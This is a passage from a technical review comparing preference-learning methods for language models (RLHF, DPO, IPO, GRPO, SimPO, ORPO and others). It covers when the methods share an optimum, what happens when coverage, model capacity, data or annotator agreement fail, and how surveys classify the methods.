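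The ideal policies also differ, even for preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. With the same rewards as before and a penalty strength of 1, the penalised Nash equilibrium gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. IPO's ideal probabilities are the same to two decimal places, which agrees with a result cited by Munos and colleagues that IPO run online approximates the Nash equilibrium. DPO's ideal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. SPPO's game has no penalty for moving away from the original policy, so its equilibrium is to answer C every time.

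The gap is widest when preferences are circular, the case that motivated both methods. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, comparing three responses. Each type has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent. Together, they prefer the second response to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each by about two to one. If the type that prefers the second response to the first is slightly rarer than the others, maximising a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty gives the first response every time. The Nash solution gives each response about a third of the time.

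Gaikwad lists non-transitive preferences as a direction without widely adopted methods, but puts two methods built for such preferences in the same class as DPO. A third method in that class, INPO, has a similar goal. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), each step balances a KL penalty with the policy's win rate against its current version. Removing these three methods would leave at most seven of the ten in the largest class.

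### SimPO and ORPO

Gaikwad also groups SimPO with ORPO as reducible pairwise methods. Let $p$ be a response's average probability per token. SimPO scores the response by $\log p$, and ORPO's preference term scores it by the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Both scores rise with $p$, so they always rank any two responses in the same order, which gives the grouping some justification.

SimPO and ORPO rank responses identically, but the margins between their scores differ. For two responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, SimPO's scores differ by 0.12, and for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 they differ by 0.69. ORPO's scores differ by 0.81 in both cases. No constant factor turns one set of margins into the other, so the two methods have different canonical scores.

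The full losses also differ in other ways. ORPO's imitation term puts it outside any framework built on margins. In the first version of the paper, Gaikwad called ORPO "offset-regularized" and gave it a reference term, which it does not have. SimPO subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from every margin, and whether it passes depends on how $\gamma$ is written. It satisfies the conditions if $\gamma$ is written as a link, but writing $\gamma$ as a bonus violates transitivity, because the bonuses around a cycle of three responses add up to $-3\gamma$.

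### Losses as logical statements

Another formal approach, from *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024), translates each loss into a statement of logic. It treats "this response is a valid answer to the prompt" as a proposition, and the model's probability for the response as the probability that the proposition is true. Many losses then share the rule that if the rejected response is valid, the preferred response must be valid too.

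Two responses give four combinations of true and false. The table shows how three losses count them when the winner has a probability of 0.6 and the loser 0.3:

| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight | ORPO | CPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Ignored | For and against | For |
| Yes | No | 0.42 | For | For | For |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | Against | Against | Against |
| No | No | 0.28 | Ignored | Ignored | For |
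| Total for ÷ total against | | | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the logarithm of the ratio in the last row. For ORPO the ratio is

$$\frac{p_w(1-p_l)}{p_l(1-p_w)}$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the winner and loser. This is exactly the odds ratio in ORPO's preference term. In words, ORPO applies the shared rule on the assumption that exactly one of the two responses is valid.

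CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) is DPO without the reference policy. Its ratio is $p_w/p_l$, which counts the top row of the table on both sides. A single formula cannot be both true and false in the same row, so Richardson and colleagues prove that the standard translation fails for CPO. They then extend the logic to record which rows count twice. The loss they call unCPO applies the rule with no further assumptions. They derived it from the table rather than finding it in the literature.

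This also gives the number of possible losses. Each row can count for the winner, against it, both or neither. A loss that uses two probabilities has four rows and therefore $4^4 = 256$ versions. DPO uses four probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference for each response, which makes 16 rows and $4^{16}$ versions, about 4.3 billion. In general, a loss that uses $n$ probabilities has $4^{2^n}$ versions. This is an upper bound, and it includes losses with "for" and "against" swapped, which would train a model to prefer the rejected response.

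The translation is most useful for seeing how losses are related and for inventing new ones. Adding a reference policy to CPO gives DPO, and adding one to ORPO gives a loss that Richardson and colleagues were the first to write down. They give SimPO and ORPO different formulas, whereas Gaikwad groups the two together. They represent SimPO's $\gamma$ as an invented reference policy, which works only if no three responses in the data have all been compared with one another. If A must lead B by $\gamma$ and B must lead C by $\gamma$, then A must lead C by $2\gamma$, but SimPO uses $\gamma$ for every pair.

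Like Opal, the logic leaves a lot out. Before translating, Richardson and colleagues set aside length normalisation, extra SFT terms, $\beta$ and the choice between logistic and squared loss, so DPO and IPO have the same logical content. The weights in the table also assume that the two responses are valid independently of each other, which is a convention of the logic rather than a fact about language models.

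### How GRPO can be "secretly DPO" and provably different

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that GRPO is an online form of DPO, while Gaikwad proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. The two results are compatible, and Gaikwad cites *It Takes Two* as support because it identifies GRPO's normalisation as a source of distinct behaviour.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* shows why in its proof, which expresses GRPO's gradient, for right-or-wrong rewards and without clipping, as a weighted sum over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With $m$ right and $n$ wrong answers in a group of $K$, each pair has weight $1/(K\sqrt{mn})$. In a group of four, that is 0.144 if one answer is right and 0.125 if two are. This variation doesn't affect the paper's theorem, which is that GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting". But it is enough to prove GRPO different under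 Gaikwad's test, which is whether a pair's weight depends on the rest of the group.

The definition behind "secretly DPO" is even looser. Wu, Ma and colleagues allow any coefficients on the good and bad responses. Taken literally, their definition includes SFT on good responses, since the coefficient on bad responses can be zero.

Their experiments used groups of two with right-or-wrong rewards, where Gaikwad's witness does not work. A right answer always leads a wrong one by 2, because the group has no other responses to change the margin. With graded rewards, groups of two fail a different condition, because the margins are not differences between fixed scores. If responses a, b and c have rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, then a leads b by 2 and b leads c by 2, but a leads c by 2 rather than 4.

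Even two-response GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is not DPO, for a reason the witness does not use. The witness's margins are differences between advantages, which GRPO calculates from the judge's rewards. DPO calculates its margin from the policy's own probabilities, so it gives a pair less weight as the policy learns that pair. GRPO still gives the two answers advantages of +1 and −1 whenever it samples them together.

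## Proofs that a shared optimum does not mean a shared result

The proof that RLHF and DPO share an ideal policy relies on conditions that real training rarely meets:

- The preference data is unlimited, so it reveals the true choice probabilities.
- The data covers every response that the policy might give.
- The model's parameters can produce the ideal policy, and RLHF's reward model can represent the true reward.
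- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward function for everyone.

Theorists have removed these conditions one at a time. Removing any of the first three can make RLHF and DPO give different results. Azar and colleagues proved that the two still give the same result without the Bradley-Terry model, but that result can differ from what people want on average.

### Responses missing from the data

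Suppose the reference policy gives the nervous user the blunt reply half the time and the warm reply half the time. It never suggests the hour-by-hour rehearsal plan, so no recorded comparison includes the plan. If the blunt reply has a reward of 0.5, the warm one has a reward of 1.5 and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the warm reply 73% of the time and the blunt one 27%. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities, so a policy that gives the warm reply 7.3% of the time, the blunt one 2.7% and the rehearsal plan 90% also has the lowest possible loss.

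RLHF rules this policy out because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reference policy never gives the plan, the penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes does. A real language model would give the plan some tiny probability. If that probability were one in a million, the policy above would have a KL divergence of about 12.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true reward, with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ over the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy gives some response zero probability, some policies that meet this assumption still have a KL-penalised objective of minus infinity. The paper proves a similar result for IPO.

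For RLHF, they assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. This is reasonable because developers often clip or normalise scores. The reference policy pays no penalty, so a better policy must gain enough reward to cover its own penalty, and it can gain at most $2R'$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

With $R' = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ the limit is 4, well below the 12 above.

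The theorem compares two kinds of coverage. Global coverage means that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. Local coverage requires this only of policies within the KL limit, possibly with a smaller constant $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$. DPO needs global coverage, which limits its shortfall from the best objective value to the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits its shortfall to the order of $C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

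We can infer little from these limits about the size of the gap in practice. A policy can give a response 1.7% of the time when its reference probability is $10^{-100}$ and still have a KL divergence below 4, so even $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can be extremely large. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is reasonably small.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* overstates the theorem. It says online methods need coverage only of the optimal policy, and it omits the limit on scores. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF would fail under a condition that weak. The survey also attributes the result to online methods' ability to explore, but the proof relies on the KL penalty.

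Song and colleagues tested this explanation with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which extends DPO's loss with a KL penalty on the policy's own responses and uses no new preference labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Its win rates remained below those published for PPO, so the missing penalty seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

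### Policies and reward models that are too limited

Even with every response covered, DPO can go wrong if the policy isn't flexible enough. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses and a single parameter. Relabelled to match the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the policy is

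$$\pi_\theta(A) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(B) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(C) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising $\theta$ favours B at C's expense. No value of $\theta$ puts both B and C above A, as the ideal policy would.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO learns that B is better by 1 and sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. This makes C, the best response, less likely. The table shows the result for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data:

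| Method and most common pair | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RLHF, any pair | 25% | 9% | 66% | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO, A and B | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, B and C | 31% | 19% | 51% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, A and C | 12% | 2% | 87% | 1.75 | 1.09 |

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO always makes a compromise of this kind. It chooses the policy whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights determine the outcome only if the policy can't match every choice probability, and the result can then be worse than no training. RLHF avoids this here because its reward model can learn all three rewards before the policy has to compromise.

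Gopalan and colleagues present the example as evidence against Song and colleagues' claim that global coverage is sufficient for DPO. But Song and colleagues' guarantee also requires an accurate implicit reward, which no policy in this class has, so both theorems are correct.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, and a constraint stops them from absorbing the part that should change the policy. In the example, AuxDPO sets $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ whichever pair is most common. That approaches RLHF's answer when $\beta$ is large, the only case in which they prove that AuxDPO works. With $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives C 51% of the time, while RLHF gives it 66% of the time.

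They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but a model with 8 billion parameters can fit tens of thousands of comparisons without it, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the policy being too limited.

RLHF can also suffer from limited models, because its reward model may be too simple. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better, as measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

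| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

An extreme case illustrates DPO's advantage in the top right cell. If the reward model can score only length, a policy cannot learn warmth from its scores, but with DPO a flexible policy can learn it directly from the labels.

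When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can represent exactly the same reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy is too limited, RLHF can still outperform online DPO, even if online DPO uses a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF.

They also argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each word, so its ideal probabilities depend on the rewards of every possible continuation and on how likely the reference policy is to write each one. This may be why a small reward model can train a much larger policy, as in InstructGPT.

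The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with another model's judgments treated as ground truth. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO won when only the last part of the reward model was trained. Both results match the theory, though the models are tiny by current standards.

### Too little data

With limited data, RLHF and DPO can separate even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues study a task in which a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this simplicity. DPO's target also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow, so it can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the reward is on the order of

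$$\frac{k\log d}{n} \;\text{ for reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

For $k = 10$ and $d = 1000$, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, leaving constants aside.

This result is narrower than it looks because the smaller error requires a method that limits the reward model to $k$ features. Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for a computationally efficient alternative. Their proof that DPO must have an error of order $d/n$ applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. Ordinary reward models use neither method. But in a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned more from small datasets than DPO did.

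### How the response pairs are chosen

Unless choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's ideal policy usually depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, however flexible the policy is. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses the effects of sampling mainly for IPO, which favours responses with high win rates against the sampled ones.

Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. X beats both of the others, but if the dataset samples all three equally, Y has a win rate of 60% and X only 57%, because Y beats Z by a wider margin. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then favours Y. It favours X only if Z makes up less than a quarter of the samples.

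The paper proves that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO favour such a winner for every set of preferences. A developer can always find a distribution that works for a particular set of preferences, but only by already knowing something about those preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly however the developer samples them.

Sampling still affects how strongly IPO favours the best response, and a better source of responses can produce a less varied policy. For example, a prompt might have two good responses and many bad ones that lose to both, with 73% of people preferring the first good response to the second. If nearly all the sampled responses are bad, both good responses win almost every comparison, and IPO makes them about equally likely. If the samples contain only the two good responses, their win rates are 62% and 38%, and IPO with $\beta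 = 0.1$ makes the first ten times as likely as the second.

Developers often train in several rounds, using the latest policy to generate responses and sometimes making it the new reference policy. The paper proves that this can make the policy collapse onto a few responses or oscillate indefinitely.

DPO can collapse onto one response if it replaces its reference policy with the newly trained policy after every round. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $n$. In the original example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives C 53% of the time after one round and 99% after five. RLHF would do the same if it replaced its reference policy after every round.

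The policy can oscillate when preferences are circular. If it mostly gives A, the next round favours whatever beats A, and the round after that favours whatever beats the new favourite. The risk is greatest when each update is large and most samples come from the current policy. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee convergence.

### Annotators who disagree

Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if every individual follows it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider several types of people, each with their own reward function, and take the average reward as the goal. One of their examples has three equally common types who disagree about the length of a summary:

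| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Ideal policy for the average reward | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| DPO's policy | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.2% |

The last two rows assume $\beta = 1$, a uniform reference policy and equal sampling of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO raises responses in order of their Borda count, which is the chance of beating a randomly sampled alternative. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks them first even though they have the lowest average reward. The dataset counts each preference as one choice, whether it is strong or weak.

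The sampling of pairs matters here too. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks higher, even with unlimited data and full coverage.

RLHF with a single reward model has the same problem and reaches the same policy. Neither method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, because the data doesn't contain it. For example, an even split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two-thirds of people prefer the first by 1 point and the rest prefer the second by 3.2. In the latter case, the second response has the higher average reward.

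RLHF and direct alignment differ when the developer knows which type of person gave each label. RLHF can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. Shirali and colleagues construct a direct loss that also finds the right policy, but it requires a label from every type on every pair and uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no direct loss can use the other pairs and still be guaranteed to find the right policy. With less information, such as two labels from each annotator, a developer can correct DPO only approximately.

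### The case for equivalence

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can produce the same policy even with limited data and poor coverage. The main condition is that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of functions. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains DPO's best policy. Under these conditions, RLHF fits a reward model and then finds its ideal policy, which is the same policy that DPO finds directly.

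This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, who limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so their two methods optimise over different sets of functions. If RLHF's reward model could give the unseen rehearsal plan an unlimited score, RLHF could fail as DPO does.

The theorem makes it harder to explain why online training often works better in practice. Responses sampled from the policy contain no new information about human preferences if a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations by training Pythia models to summarise forum posts. To keep the loss the same, they used DPO for both kinds of training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. (Shi and colleagues also use the name "online DPO", but their version gets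 new judgements from the true judge.)

The online version outperformed the offline one by 10 to 12 points, whichever fraction of the preference data the researchers used. Both versions had the same regulariser, so the researchers argue that DPO's weaker control of the KL divergence cannot fully explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training also improved an offline DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from a narrow set of responses.

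The explanation they favour is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are ideal for simple rules. DPO must search through all policies. This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested it in two ways:

- With summaries of only two words, there is little to plan, so writing is about as easy as judging. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
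- With ROUGE-L, a score that measures word overlap with a human-written summary, a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that predicts ROUGE-L poorly would give poor feedback whatever the reason. The original gap is also compatible with the equivalence theorem, because real reward models don't meet its conditions. They start from the same network as the policy but calculate their scores differently.

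*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges a related explanation, that DPO's implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as judge them. The paper proves that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ while increasing the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy gives a correct answer with probability $10^{-20}$, the trained model will still almost never give one.

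They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO's loss generated no valid routes, even though it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, whereas an ordinary reward model scores an internal representation that paraphrases may share. In their experiments, ordinary reward models performed better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit rewards performed as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

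This undermines part of Swamy and colleagues' reasoning but doesn't refute their claim about policies, because Razin and colleagues measured how well models rank responses. In the Hamiltonian experiment, the model learned to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, which shows that a low DPO loss can reveal very little about a policy.

### Which methods each assumption separates

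| Assumption removed | Who proves what | Which methods come apart |
|---|---|---|
| The data covers every response | Song and colleagues: DPO and IPO can drift infinitely far from the reference policy, while RLHF with bounded scores cannot | RLHF from DPO and IPO |
| The policy can represent the ideal | Gopalan and colleagues: DPO can do worse than no training. Shi and colleagues: RLHF is at least as good as DPO | RLHF from DPO |
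| The reward model can represent the true reward | Shi and colleagues: DPO is at least as good as RLHF if the policy is flexible enough | DPO from RLHF |
| Both of the above, but the two models represent the same functions | Shi and colleagues: RLHF and offline DPO tie | Online DPO from both |
| Data is unlimited | Shi and colleagues: reward learning can need far fewer comparisons when the reward is simple | RLHF from DPO, with a specialised reward-learning method |
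| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*: the ideal policy depends on which pairs are sampled, and repeated rounds can oscillate | The same method from itself, on different samples |
| All annotators share one reward function | Shirali and colleagues: DPO follows the Borda count instead of the average reward | DPO and single-reward RLHF from the best policy on average, but not from each other |

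## How surveys sort the methods and how released models combine them

A theorem usually compares two or three methods, while a survey may cover dozens. Survey authors therefore sort methods by a few properties, and they end up with different groups because they choose different properties.

### Six sorting principles

*A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives each method up to 13 labels under four headings: reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimisation. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) object in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that these headings overlap, since reinforcement learning is a kind of optimisation. The headings do overlap, but separate labels under them record the two meanings of "online": whether the responses come from the current policy, and whether new judgements arrive during training.

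In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) divide training into model, data, feedback and algorithm. They borrow the gradient coefficient from *DeepSeekMath* and sort algorithms by how many responses are needed to calculate it: one (point-wise), two (pair-wise) or a whole list (list-wise). A fourth group contains techniques that don't change the model's parameters, such as rewriting the user's prompt. They don't separate online from offline algorithms because DPO can run either way.

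Two of the surveys sort methods by criteria closer to the loss. Liu and colleagues cover only DPO and its descendants, which they sort by the part of DPO each one changes: the data strategy, the learning framework, the constraint on the policy, or a property of the model such as its bias towards long answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, by Raheja and Pochhi, uses three axes: the preference model, the form of regularisation and the data distribution.

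The two most recent surveys begin with the data. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, follows the data through a pipeline, asking where the responses come from, who or what judges them, and in what form the judgements reach the policy. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts methods by the form of the feedback. Ordinal feedback records which response is better, cardinal feedback records how good a response is, and linguistic feedback consists of comments or edits. A further division separates methods that use a reward model from those that don't.

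Here is where five common methods fall in each scheme:

| Survey | RLHF with PPO | RLAIF | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Explicit reward, human pairs, on-policy | The same, with AI pairs | Implicit reward, human pairs, off-policy | Implicit reward, good/bad labels, off-policy | No entry |
| Gao and colleagues | Point-wise | Appears under data and feedback | Pair-wise | Point-wise | List-wise |
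| Liu and colleagues | Background only | Outside the scheme | Starting point | Data strategy (point-wise feedback) | Background only |
| Raheja and Pochhi | Bradley-Terry, explicit KL, online | No entry | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, offline | Prospect theory, implicit KL, offline | Bradley-Terry, "group relative", online |
| Song | Online, point-wise | No entry | Offline, pair-wise | Offline, point-wise | Online, group-wise |
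| *Complex Feedback* | Ordinal, reward model | Ordinal, model-generated | Ordinal, no reward model | Cardinal, no reward model | Not named |

### Where the schemes disagree

GRPO is the hardest method to classify. Gao and colleagues call it list-wise in their main text because each advantage depends on the whole group, but an appendix calls it point-wise by its loss because it trains on each response separately. Their test also fits poorly with their classification of KTO as point-wise. KTO estimates its reference point from other responses in the batch, so its gradient coefficient depends on more than one response too.

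In the taxonomy of Liu and colleagues, GRPO is a method that divides annotators into groups and minimises the loss of the worst-off group. It shares only its acronym with the GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which groups responses. Liu and colleagues mention the *DeepSeekMath* method only in their background section, as a way of running reinforcement learning without a value model.

"Point-wise" also means different things in different surveys. Wang and colleagues call DPO point-wise because its implicit reward gives each response its own score, while Gao and colleagues call it pair-wise because its loss needs two responses. Both descriptions are correct, but merging the two tables without checking the definitions would introduce an error.

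KTO's classification varies because its labels can be derived from comparisons. *Complex Feedback* classifies KTO's good/bad labels as cardinal and DPO's comparisons as ordinal, but developers can turn DPO data into KTO data by marking every winner good and every loser bad. This changes the form of the feedback but not its content, since "good" then means only that the response beat one particular rival.

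How far apart a taxonomy places RLHF and DPO depends on what it is designed to track. Raheja and Pochhi separate them on two of three axes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) finds a single difference, that only RLHF creates a separate reward model. This is worth recording for someone who needs to know which models exist, but the number of axes on which two methods differ does not measure how differently they behave.

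Song's table sorts 41 methods by their data, so it doesn't record differences between their losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have identical entries in all six columns because all four use offline data, random selection and pairs, even though DPO and IPO have different ideal policies. DPO and iterative DPO have the same loss but get separate rows because they take their responses from different sources.

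Song offers a common objective, in which training maximises a function of an "alignment measure" between the policy's preferences and the recorded signals. Since the measure can be almost anything, the formula excludes very little. Song's formula for GRPO is more specific, but it omits the division by the standard deviation, which makes it closer to RLOO.

*Complex Feedback* tests its sorting principle on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators vote on each pair of responses, score the difference and explain their choice. The survey measures how well each kind of feedback predicts the majority's choice, and finds that one annotator's vote provides most of the information, while scores and comments add little. The design favours this result because that vote is itself counted in the majority. With three annotators, a vote agrees with the majority at least two-thirds of the time on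 average, regardless of the responses' content.

In a second, more useful measurement, the comments carried about 0.89 bits of information about the size of an annotator's score beyond what the vote revealed, and roughly none after the researchers shuffled them. So the comments contain information about preference strength that methods such as DPO discard by training only on choices. However, the same annotator wrote the comment and gave the score, so both may partly record the same judgement.

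### Why RLAIF keeps disappearing

None of the six surveys divides methods mainly by whether the judge is a human or an AI. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, Anthropic's version of RLAIF differs from on-policy RLHF in one of 13 labels. Song discusses AI judges at length, but the survey's table has no column for them, so RLAIF with PPO would get the same entries as RLHF. *Complex Feedback* treats the source of a judgement as a secondary dimension. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) observe in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that RLAIF makes feedback easier to obtain but requires as much computation as the standard pipeline.

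This is right when sorting by objective, because only the reward $r$ differs, but $r$ determines what the policy learns. With the original rewards and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gave the nervous user the warm reply about 40% of the time. If an AI judge swapped the two rewards, the ideal policy would give that reply about 8% of the time.

By contrast, changing the loss from DPO with $\beta = 1$ to IPO with $\beta = 0.2$ shifts the ideal probabilities of responses A, B and C from the earlier example by only about one percentage point each. Yet a scheme based on objectives would classify the new loss as a new method and the new judge as a detail. Real AI judges seldom reverse human preferences so neatly, and experiments are needed to measure how much they change a trained model.

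### Raheja and Pochhi's three axes

Raheja and Pochhi claim more for their scheme than the other survey authors do. They write that it is "not merely organizational" but predictive, because particular combinations of choices lead to particular failures. They also claim that one formula, ΨPO, covers every method in their main table.

That formula is GPO's convex loss on DPO's margin, and confusing it with ΨPO can change what a model learns. In the original ΨPO, choosing the identity function for $\Psi$ gives IPO, as Gao and colleagues and *Complex Feedback* correctly report. Raheja and Pochhi require only that $\Psi$ be convex, which allows the identity function. In their formula, however, that choice makes the loss equal to the margin, so minimising it would push the preferred response further and further below the rejected one.

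The theorem derives DPO, IPO and SLiC from the formula. Of the seven methods in the table, only DPO and IPO fit it. The losses of SimPO, ORPO and KTO are not functions of DPO's margin, and PPO and GRPO need rewards for responses the policy has just generated, which a dataset of recorded pairs doesn't contain.

Several entries in the table are also in the wrong column. The table lists IPO's preference model as "squared margin", which is a loss. It lists GRPO's regularisation as "group relative", which describes how GRPO calculates advantages, and omits GRPO's KL penalty. It also lists Bradley-Terry as GRPO's preference model. This can be correct when the reward comes from a model trained on comparisons, but not when a program checks the answer to a maths problem, because that reward involves no comparisons.

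The survey gives conflicting causes for two of the failures it predicts. One is mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same answer every time. The introduction attributes it to KL penalties that are too strong, but the later table of failures attributes it to weak regularisation and recommends a stronger penalty. The table is right, as the example with responses A, B and C shows. The ideal policy gives C more than 99.9% of the time when $\beta$, which sets the penalty's strength, is 0.1, but only 23% of the time when $\beta$ is 10, close to the reference policy's 20%.

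The other conflict concerns likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training. The survey's introduction attributes this to the limits of offline data, but its table attributes it to an asymmetry in DPO's gradient. The survey claims that the loss is more sensitive to the log-probability of the rejected response than to that of the preferred one. But DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the sensitivities are equal in size and opposite in sign, as another equation on the same page implies.

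The asymmetry does exist for plain probabilities. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.3, a small change to the rejected response's probability affects the loss twice as much as an equal change to the preferred one's. This ratio is the same for every loss that uses DPO's margin, including IPO, which the survey recommends as a remedy. IPO may still help because the shape of its loss stops the margin from widening once it reaches a target, but this is unrelated to the asymmetry.

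A larger problem is that half of the causes in the table aren't on the axes. Of the six failures it lists, two come from the strength of regularisation and one from offline data, but the other three come from errors in the reward, bias in the reward model and DPO's gradient. None comes from the choice of preference model, which is the first axis. The survey also cites a finding that DPO over-optimises in the same way as RLHF, sometimes before it has gone through its data once. The axes would have suggested a difference, since the two methods have different labels for regularisation and data.

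The practical guide that follows recommends SimPO as the default. It includes a row for developers who have only good/bad labels, but no column for KTO, the method designed for such labels.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats PPO, DPO, KTO, GRPO and several others as instances of one mechanism, and classifies losses partly by whether the update weight stays positive at every margin. If it does, the margin on a pair where every annotator prefers the same response never settles at a finite value. This prediction is easier to test because it comes from a calculation on the loss. For DPO and IPO it repeats Azar and colleagues' result, but the same test can be applied to a new loss in a few lines of algebra.

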